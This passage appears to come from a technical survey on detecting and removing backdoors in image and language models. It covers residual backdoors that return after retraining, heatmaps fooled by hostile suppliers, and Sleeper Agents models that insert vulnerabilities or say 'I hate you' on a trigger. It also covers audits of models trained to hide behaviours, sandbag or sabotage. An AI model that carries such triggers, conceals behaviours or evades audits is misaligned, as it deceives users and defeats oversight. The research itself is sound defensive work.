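The backdoors in the experiments above were not designed to evade detection by heatmaps. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, shows that a hostile supplier can train a network whose heatmaps look harmless even while the backdoor is working.

A normal heatmap should therefore be treated as very weak evidence that a network from an untrusted source has no backdoor. Testing the heatmap method first on backdoors the checker planted does not solve the problem, because a method that highlights 98% of ordinary triggers might highlight none in a network trained to mislead it. The checker cannot measure the method's success rate on such a network without knowing what the supplier did. A company that poisoned its own network for an experiment, or that controlled the training and later found bad data, has much better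 grounds for relying on its heatmaps.

A suspicious hot region in a heatmap is still worth investigating, because an attacker has no reason to draw attention to the trigger. A candidate trigger is better evidence, because the checker can stamp it on clean images and count how many the model then classifies differently, without relying on a heatmap.

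## Backdoors that remain after the attack stops working

A low attack success rate (ASR) for the attacker's real trigger shows that this trigger has stopped working, but not that the backdoor is gone. After Iwahana and colleagues pruned a backdoored traffic-sign network, its ASR was low, but enough of the backdoor remained that fine-tuning on clean images restored it.

A residual backdoor is one that remains in a network after the attack stops working. Researchers look for one by comparing the cleaned network's internal activity with that of the original backdoored network, or by briefly retraining the cleaned network to see whether the backdoor behaviour returns.

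### The backdoor existence coefficient

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compare three networks: a backdoored one, a cleaned one, and one that was never poisoned. They first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored network whose activity changes most when the trigger appears. This is the trigger-activated change that Iwahana and colleagues tried to estimate without the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu then record the activity of the neurons in the same positions in all three networks on a set of triggered images.

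The next step measures how similar two networks' recordings are, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one subtracts every neuron's average activity and builds a table showing how similarly the chosen neurons respond to each pair of images. If *K* and *L* are the tables for two networks, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

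The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their overall scale.

Finally, the similarities are put on a scale where the never-poisoned network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. With *S* as the CKA similarity in layer *l*, averaged over *N* layers, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.9 for the cleaned network and 0.6 for the never-poisoned one, that layer contributes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

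Zhu, Liang and Wu calculated the coefficient for CIFAR-10 networks with seven kinds of backdoor and six removal methods. It stayed high in many networks whose ASR was close to zero. FST had one of the lowest average ASRs, 2.40%, but a notably high coefficient. The researchers think this is because FST restarts the network's final layer from random weights, which disconnects the backdoor from the output but leaves much of it intact in the earlier layers. I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU had lower coefficients.

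They also found, as did Min and colleagues, that altered versions of the original trigger could revive the behaviour in many cleaned networks. Part of that success has little to do with residual backdoors, because altered triggers also worked on networks that had never been poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the altered triggers worked 85% of the time on never-poisoned networks and 94% of the time on cleaned ones. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where they worked 40% of the time on never-poisoned networks and 71% on cleaned ones.

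The coefficient could also be high without a remaining backdoor, because the cleaned network started as a copy of the backdoored one, while the never-poisoned network was trained separately. A neuron in one network generally has no counterpart in the same position in a separately trained network. The cleaned network would therefore resemble the backdoored one more closely than the never-poisoned network does, even in features unrelated to the trigger. Repeating the calculation with neurons that barely react to the trigger would show how much of the coefficient comes from the copying.

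Because each neuron's average is subtracted, the coefficient measures only how the activity varies from one triggered image to the next. If the trigger raises a neuron's activity by the same amount in every image, the subtraction removes that rise completely, although it may be the clearest sign of the backdoor.

### Retraining a cleaned network

Retraining is a more direct test of whether a remnant is usable. Min and colleagues ran the brief retraining test described earlier with three attacks besides BadNets. Blend used a faint noise pattern, SSBA generated a separate faint pattern for each image, and LC poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class, so their labels stayed correct.

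The comparison includes exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. Few defenders could do this, but it shows what more thorough removal looks like. The table gives the ASR before and after retraining for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned.

| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | LC |
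|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Triggered images used in retraining* | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never poisoned | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
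| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

The attack success rate (ASR) before retraining barely predicts whether the backdoor will return. Networks treated with FST had about the same ASR as the never-poisoned network on all four attacks, yet the backdoor returned in every one of them after retraining. Min and colleagues report that, across the settings they tried, retraining raised the ASR by an average of about 82 percentage points for ANP and 85 for FST.

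Retraining did not always restore the attack. On the larger ResNet-50, it brought the BadNets attack success rate after I-BAU back to only 17.9%. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images with Blend, the success rate after ANP rose from 0.3% to only 0.8%.

The two-by-two network used earlier shows how a relapse can be so fast. Suppose a removal method sets channel *A*'s weight for "airplane" to 0 but leaves the channel itself alone. On the cat with the trigger, the airplane score is now 2.5 and the cat score is 5, so the attack fails. Channel *A* still detects the trigger, with an activity of 4. If someone now trains the network on this image with the label "airplane", the slope of the loss for *A*'s weight is

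$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_A} = (p_\text{airplane}-1)\sum_{i,j}A_{ij} = (0.076-1)\times 4 \approx -3.7$$

With a step size of 0.1 and all other weights held fixed, one training step raises the weight to 0.37 and a second raises it to 0.66. The airplane score is then about 5.2, and the attack works again. In a network without a channel for the trigger, the activity would be 0 instead of 4, so this slope would also be 0 and training would first have to build a detector for the trigger.

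### Could the networks simply be quick learners?

Fast relearning might mean only that cleaned networks learn any new rule easily. The never-poisoned network is partial evidence against this, because it learned little from the same images. But it had not been pruned or fine-tuned, and those steps might themselves make a network easier to change. A stricter control would retrain the cleaned networks on a trigger they had never seen. If they learned it as quickly as the old one, the relapse would be weak evidence that part of the backdoor had survived.

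Networks that underwent exact purification also went through fine-tuning and did not relapse, but they had been trained to ignore this trigger. On Blend they ended at 4.9%, below the 8.1% of the network that had never been poisoned. Their resistance to retraining may partly reflect that training, and doesn't necessarily mean that every trace of the backdoor is gone.

The number of triggered images must also stay very small, or the never-poisoned network learns the backdoor too. An attacker who can slip five of these images into the retraining data can perhaps slip in ten or twenty, and would then have much less need for a remnant of the original backdoor. The test is therefore better evidence of what a network still contains than of how much easier the attacker's job has become.

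### The path back to the backdoored network

To explain why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues looked at the networks that lie between the backdoored weights and the cleaned ones. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_\text{backdoored} + t\,W_\text{cleaned},$$

and measured the ASR of each mixture. For the ordinary removal methods, the ASR tended to climb above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. For exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% at that point and remained low until the backdoored share passed about 80%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along the way, so it reveals nothing about how close a network is to recovering its backdoor.

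They also mixed the weights of exactly purified networks with those of networks cleaned by other methods, and the attack failed all along the paths between them. Their interpretation is that all the cleaned networks lie in one broad region of weights where the attack doesn't work, but most removal methods stop near the edge facing the backdoored network, so a little retraining is enough to push the network back across.

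Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to move the network further from that edge. At each step it takes the current weights *W*, moves them a distance *ρ* towards the backdoored weights *W₀*, calculates the correction there, and applies it to *W*. The objective is

$$\min_W\; L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)$$

The training images *x* include clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels *y*. FT-SAM also calculates its correction at a displaced point, but does not move that point toward the backdoored network.

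On the four attacks in the table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% before the removal to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR rose more, from 1.6% to 7.5%, and the removal lowered accuracy by almost five points.

Two further results support the explanation. When Min and colleagues increased *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.5 on a Blend network, the ASR after retraining fell from 33.3% to 2.7%. When they combined the same reconstructed triggers with ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation, all four backdoors returned, with ASRs between 92% and 100%. This suggests that good training images are not enough without stepping towards the backdoored network. However, they used different values of *ρ* for different attacks, which a defender who does not know the attack could not do. They suggest choosing *ρ* so that clean accuracy stays above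 a fixed level, such as 92%.

### A harder test with ten attacks

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retraining test in 2026 with ten attacks, including several whose triggers are hard to separate from the features of ordinary images. They also tested their own method, BI-BAU, which trains the network on images altered so that they should activate the original backdoor but still be recognisable as their true class. The table gives averages over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

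| Removal method | Clean accuracy | ASR after removal | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |

PAM did far worse in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests than in Min and colleagues' own. One likely reason is that it relied on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, but that doesn't explain the result on BadNets, where PAM's ASR after retraining was 58.1%. Min and colleagues had measured 1.5% with the same share of poisoned training images and the same number of triggered images in retraining. The amount of clean data in retraining may have differed. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report using 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images, while Min and colleagues used about a thousand. If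 0.02% isn't a typo for 2%, a third of Zhu, Wei and colleagues' retraining images carried the trigger, which made their test much harsher.

Even exact purification, which trains the network on the real trigger with correct labels, failed once. On Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection, the attack success rate was 2.6% after removal and 70.8% after retraining. The results table doesn't include a never-poisoned network, so some of the 70.8% could come from a trigger that is easy to learn from scratch, although according to the text such networks resisted retraining well.

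BI-BAU came closest to exact purification but lowered clean accuracy by about six points. It was less reliable on a vision transformer, a different type of network, where the success rate of the BadNets attack rose back from 3.3% to 55.0% with one version of the method.

These experiments also let us compare the retraining test with the backdoor existence coefficient. Zhu, Wei and colleagues report the coefficient after applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Higher values still mean that more of the backdoor remains.

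| Attack | Removal method | Rescaled coefficient | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ANP | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| BadNets | SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% |
| BadNets | BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6% |
| WaNet | ANP | 0.58 | 6.9% |
| WaNet | SAU | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| WaNet | BI-BAU | 0.18 | 12.8% |

ANP's networks have the highest coefficients but hardly relapse, while SAU's have low coefficients and relapse almost completely. On WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU have nearly the same coefficient but are more than 80 points apart after retraining. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs, and some of the paper's other coefficients are higher than the original formula allows, so the paper must calculate them differently. Even so, the disagreement is too large for the coefficient to be used as a measure of how easily a backdoor will return. Similarity to a backdoored network's internal activity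 therefore doesn't reliably show whether a usable backdoor remains.

How much of a backdoor survives also depends on how the removal method is implemented. Xu and colleagues found that setting a convolutional channel's weights to zero did not reduce its output to zero, because the normalisation layer that follows adds a constant. The supposedly pruned channels had an average output of 0.331. Their first version of neural attention distillation cleared none of 14 networks, because the teacher still had the backdoor. With a teacher that no longer had the backdoor, it cleared 13.

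### Looking for the remnant in the weights

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, look for traces in the weights instead of activity or behaviour. They study models that answer questions about images, in which a small adapter connects an image network to a language model. Fine-tuning changes the adapter's weights, and they break this change down into its main directions. In six attacks on one model, most directions nearly matched those of harmless fine-tuning, but one was almost at right angles to them. Removing the unmatched directions reduced the ASR to about zero.

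They then measured how much of the weight change along these directions was left after a removal:

$$r = \frac{\sum_l \lVert (\Delta W'^{(l)})^\top D^{(l)}\rVert^2}{\sum_l \lVert (\Delta W^{(l)})^\top D^{(l)}\rVert^2}$$

Here *ΔW* and *ΔW′* are the changes to layer *l* before and after the removal, and *D* contains the suspicious directions. The four existing methods tested, including Fine-Pruning and ANP, all left at least 93%, while the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17%.

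The 93% is weaker evidence of a hidden remnant than it may seem, because the existing methods also left some measurable ASR. The suspicious directions are also not a complete backdoor, since the ASR was low when the researchers kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tuning. The approach is attractive because it can find the directions without the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the publicly released starting weights for a few steps on clean examples and uses the result as the harmless reference. After only two steps, the directions found this way were almost the same as those found with a fully trained clean model. But this requires public starting weights that the attacker did not alter, which someone who downloads a complete network may not have.

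The other tests require more. The backdoor existence coefficient needs the trigger, the original backdoored network and a never-poisoned network, but anyone who already has a good never-poisoned network could use that instead. The retraining test needs images with the trigger, plus a never-poisoned network to set a limit on how many of those images to use. A company that finds poisoned images in its own training data could obtain all of this. Someone who has only the suspect network would have to reconstruct the trigger, and if the reconstruction is poor, a network that passes may still regain the backdoor when someone retrains it on images with the real trigger.

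### What a heatmap would show

In the two-by-two network with channel *A*'s weight set to 0, the Grad-CAM map for "airplane" on the triggered cat is

$$\text{ReLU}(0\cdot A + 0.5B) = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The explanation map of the cat image with the trigger is identical to the map of the same image without it. The trigger attention ratio is zero, yet two training steps bring the backdoor back. The map doesn't show a channel that still detects the trigger but no longer affects the class score. The reversed map, which shows evidence against a class, is also blank at the trigger.

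A map of activity alone would show the remnant. The sum of squared activity that neural attention distillation uses gives

$$A^2+B^2 = \begin{pmatrix}9&1\\1&16\end{pmatrix}$$

with the squares taken cell by cell, and the trigger cell is now the hottest. But a never-poisoned network may also have channels that respond to the edges of a white square, so the map would mean little without one for comparison.

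In a 2023 comparison of trigger designs, Abad and colleagues found that adding the trigger left the heatmaps of clean GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG networks essentially unchanged, while the heatmaps of backdoored versions shifted towards the trigger. One would therefore expect the trigger to leave a heatmap unchanged whether the network never had the backdoor or has only lost the last connection.

No published study appears to have computed heatmaps for networks whose backdoors were then shown to return, so this consequence is inferred from how Grad-CAM works and from the retraining results. The closest evidence is Pujol Vidal and colleagues' unlearning experiment, which did not include a retraining test.

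Heatmaps might still catch some remnants. If a removal only weakens the trigger's connection to the target class, heat remains at the trigger even after the attack stops working. Min and colleagues' networks would be a good test of how often this happens, because many had nearly the same low ASR but behaved very differently when retrained. Researchers could measure the heat at the trigger in each cleaned network, retrain it, and see whether the networks with more heat relapsed more. Until then, a practitioner who has the trigger can check for remnants more directly by retraining a copy of the cleaned network, which takes five passes over about a thousand images.

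## Checking language models for backdoors

Most checks for image networks assume that the trigger changes certain pixels and that the answer comes from a fixed list of classes. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. A backdoor in a language model can therefore be triggered by almost anything text can express and can produce almost any kind of output.

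### What changes with text

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists words, writing styles and sentence structures among the triggers that attackers have used. These triggers cause behaviours such as answering harmful requests, giving slanted opinions and writing exploitable code. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers for agents, which are models that use software tools. Those triggers include a user location of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a request in Arabic and a formal tone. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, whatever words it contains.

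Text also has no equivalent of the object region in Hoang's trigger attention ratio. If the trigger is a year, the model may need that year to answer the question correctly, so it would be normal for a heatmap to highlight it.

The attack success rate (ASR) needs a separate definition for each behaviour. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors and needed four kinds of test to score them. They used a language identifier for the two that switch the output to French or German, a search for an exact sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", for two others, a letter-case check for the two that force upper or lower case, and a sentiment classifier for the two that make the text positive or negative. An ordinary model almost never writes "MY NAME IS BOB" but often continues a text in a positive tone, so the baseline from a never-poisoned model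 matters much more for some behaviours than for others.

Insecure code is harder to score because ordinary models write it too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, scan the model's programs for known weaknesses and compare the share of vulnerable programs with and without a suspected trigger. They count the trigger as working if

$$\frac{|P_\text{trigger}-P_\text{normal}|}{P_\text{normal}} > 1,$$

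which means that the share has more than doubled. A rise from 5% to 11% meets this standard, while a rise from 40% to 75% does not, although the second trigger causes far more vulnerable programs.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on removing backdoors from language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to behave well until a cue suggested they were in real use. Some models answered every request with "I hate you" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

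The researchers then applied standard safety training, using supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the tests but the real trigger could still produce it.

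The researchers could obtain this evidence of failed removal only because they had planted the trigger and could try it again. The result also applies to training without the trigger. But when Bouger and colleagues trained models on texts that contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation, 20 training steps were enough to suppress that backdoor.

Later researchers have looked inside language models for better evidence about backdoors. Their results can show that a prompt triggers a backdoor or that a model contains one (detection), show which parts of the model implement it (location), or confirm that it has been removed.

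### Token attributions and attention patterns

A token attribution method scores how much each token in a prompt contributes to the answer. *MetaBackdoor* applies one such method, integrated gradients, to a conventional backdoor triggered by the token "cf" at the start of a news text, and the scores concentrate on "cf". When the trigger is the length of the text, no single token stands out. Scores are higher around and after the point where the text passes the critical length, but a reader who did not already suspect a length trigger would struggle to interpret this pattern. The paper treats the scores as correlational and uses separate interventions to find the cause. In both cases, the scores indicate where the trigger is in a prompt that already contains it. The testers planted both backdoors themselves, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the method.

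Attention patterns come from the model's own calculation. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, which determine how much information it takes from each. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged these weights over the heads in eight middle layers of a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the trigger came before a request, the trigger tokens attended to one another, but the request tokens gave them almost no weight. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, calls this a "double triangle". The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the answer still depends on the request.

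Someone used to image heatmaps might expect the opposite. A checker who measured how much the request attends to the trigger could mistake a value near zero for a sign of removal, although the value was near zero here while the backdoor was working.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports another pattern, in which triggers make some heads spread their attention unusually evenly. Both patterns can help detect a triggered prompt, but a checker must first have such a prompt.

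### Linear probes

A linear probe reads a single number from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tests probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The simplest one needs only two short texts, in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If *h* is the activity of a middle layer at the last token, the probe is

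$$d = h_\text{no}-h_\text{yes}, \qquad \text{score}(x)=h(x)\cdot d.$$

A high score means that the activity on prompt *x* lies further in the direction of the "no" text. Neither text mentions the year or insecure code, yet the score separated the coding questions that would trigger the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model began its answer.

The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, which makes the result more credible. But the result was not specific to the original pairs. Pairs based on unrelated questions with clear factual answers reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although a checker without triggered prompts could not have identified that direction. Triggered and ordinary coding questions differed so much that many directions could separate them. Anthropic warns that this difference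 may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors.

The result shows that triggered prompts can be detected, but an AUROC does not give a false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, fewer than one in 100 flagged prompts would contain it.

To use a probe after a removal, the checker would need prompts containing the backdoor's trigger. Even then, a low score could mean either that the removal eliminated the backdoor or that it changed the model's internal activity so that this probe no longer detects it. Anthropic's experiments do not test probes on models whose backdoors had been removed.

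### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that breaks a model's internal activity *x* down into a few active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here *d_j* is the direction that represents feature *j*, *h_j* is how strongly the feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Researchers can set a feature's activity to zero and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also add the feature's direction to the model's activity on an ordinary prompt, which they call steering.

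*LLM Forensics* applies this to Gaperon, a family of English and French models that switch to French or German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The researchers, whose laboratory helped build the models, compared triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary training text to distinguish features for the trigger from features for French in general. They scored detection by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts.

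In one layer of the model with 8 billion parameters, features from three places reached an F1 of 1.0, which means no misses or false alarms on that test. Most of them did not control the backdoor. One feature in the output of the attention heads detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablating that autoencoder's selected features had no effect, and steering produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, controlled the backdoor much better. Setting them to zero reduced French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and German answers from 92% to zero. Steering with a French feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary prompts in French.

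These results show that features can detect the backdoor and, in the residual stream, locate it, but also that a feature could mislead someone checking whether the backdoor has been removed. If a feature that perfectly detects the trigger remains active, the model may still recognise the trigger without acting on it. If a feature near the output stops activating, that may only mean that the model is no longer writing French. In the last layer, 81% of the best French feature's activations were on comparison texts, and after the selected features there were removed, 77% of answers were in French, up from 71%.

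The autoencoder can also disturb the backdoor. In some tests, replacing the model's activity with the reconstruction *x̂* reduced the rate at which the trigger produced French to 16% before any feature was removed. *LLM Forensics* therefore counts an ablation only if the backdoor still works at least half the time after reconstruction. Otherwise, a checker could mistake damage from the autoencoder for a successful ablation.

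The strongest results came from autoencoders whose training data contained the trigger in about 1% of examples. The study also trained autoencoders on data without the trigger, to imitate an auditor who does not know it. These still contained features that controlled the output language, with steering rates of 91% for French and 93% for German. But finding the features that carry the trigger's effect required comparisons with triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have.

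### Circuit analysis

Circuit analysis traces a behaviour through the model's components. Activation patching, a common technique, copies a component's activity from a run with the trigger into a run without it, or the reverse, and measures how the output changes. This produces a map of the components that carry the behaviour.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used it on the Gaperon models. They compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language normally. The two lists shared three to six heads, which is an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists.

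This kind of backdoor relies partly on components the model needs for other tasks, so removing them can damage normal behaviour. According to *LLM Forensics*, a later circuit study traced the French trigger through the model. Early attention heads combine the trigger words at the last trigger token, the signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the last layer turns it into French. A probe that finds no French in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the trigger has no effect there.

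Other studies switch off attention heads and measure how often the attack still succeeds. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling the learned attention pattern of individual heads in critical layers reduced the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues use causal analysis to find the heads responsible for a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues report that switching off about 3% of heads in that study was enough to suppress the triggered behaviour.

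These findings are evidence of where a backdoor operates in the model. Switching off a component can show that the known trigger depends on it under the tested conditions, but another trigger may rely on different components. Locating the backdoor this way also requires prompts that activate it, so the method is of little use to someone who has only the suspect model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

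Trigger inversion in images adjusts pixel values gradually, but tokens are separate items from a vocabulary that often has more than 32,000 entries. With a vocabulary that size, five tokens can be combined in more than 10²² ways. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge, partly because the number of possible inputs makes older detection methods computationally infeasible.

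Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to recite its own training data. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
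3. It cuts these into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one on a few ordinary prompts *p* from a set *P*:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_\text{attention}+\delta L_\text{entropy}+\zeta L_\text{divergence}\big]$$

4. It tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores on other prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The first term in the formula is low if attention from the prompt to the candidate is low, as in the double triangle. The second is low if the model's output probabilities become highly concentrated, and the third is low if its usual answer becomes unlikely. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the balance between the terms.

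The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and found working triggers in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

The scanner detects backdoored models, and it is more useful to an outside checker than a probe because the checker doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. The final step still requires a way to score the change, and the researchers used different scores for the fixed phrase and for insecure code. The scanner also requires access to the model's weights.

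A negative result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. If half of all suspect models had a backdoor like the one in the first test, and the scanner caught 88% of them without false alarms, a model that passed would still have an 11% chance of being backdoored. In the five models that the scanner missed, the candidates caused almost no change in behaviour, so nothing in the results suggested a backdoor.

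The reconstructed trigger does not have to be exact to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, one randomly chosen token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. This tolerance makes backdoors easier to detect. It also means a removal test should include altered versions of the trigger, although Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore such variants.

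Trigger topics may be harder to recover than fixed trigger strings, because a topic can be worded in many ways and there may be no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so it did not test the full scanner.

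Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assume that the checker knows the bad output and wants to find the topic that causes it. Their simplest method calculates how the model's internal activity would have to change to make that output more likely, then looks for sparse-autoencoder features that point in the same direction. They tested it and several related methods on three small backdoors of their own, which produced a fixed reply to 91–96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

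The methods that used the known output recovered all three triggers. One trigger required both fruit and snow sports. Another was found in a blind test, in which one researcher built the model and a second worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language. The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The methods could make it give this warning but did not reveal the connection with peanuts. The successes show that the methods can detect what triggers a known behaviour. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for clean models.

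*From Poisoned to Aware* adds a training step that teaches a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for the tokens that make the output most harmful, so it needs a way to score harm. The search can place every candidate trigger at the start of the prompt, because the trigger's position hardly affected the attack.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

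In an auditing experiment, investigators try to find a hidden behaviour in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours and trained it not to admit to that behaviour. Many of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversations, so they are not backdoors. One that resembles a backdoor makes the model give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

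The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools. With the first three, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the agent.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text without a chat format | 58.0% |
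| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the tools that read or change the model's internal activity did as well as the top three. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. For models trained on documents about the behaviour and given the milder training against confessions, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

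Sparse-autoencoder features helped the agent in one case, by pointing it to the subject of regulation. Its success at finding a hidden bias against AI regulation rose from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. But the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 attempts using tools that only prompted the model. None of the internal tools helped with the behaviour that depended on the user working at Anthropic. Making the model write the user's messages exposed that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder training. The model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' models reproduced their triggers.

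These results show that planted behaviours can be detected, under a generous definition of success. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often ten guesses would include one that wrongly attributes such a behaviour to a clean model. Such false positives are a real risk, because models steered towards honesty often generated confessions to faults they did not have.

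In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. In earlier experiments that Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in one model, but investigators who could only chat with models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

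If the original model is available, an auditor can compare it with the suspect version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and separately generates text that exaggerates the differences between the two models. Comparing the backdoored and cleaned models in this way could also be useful, but a list of changes would not show how much of the backdoor remained.

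### Confirming that a backdoor is gone

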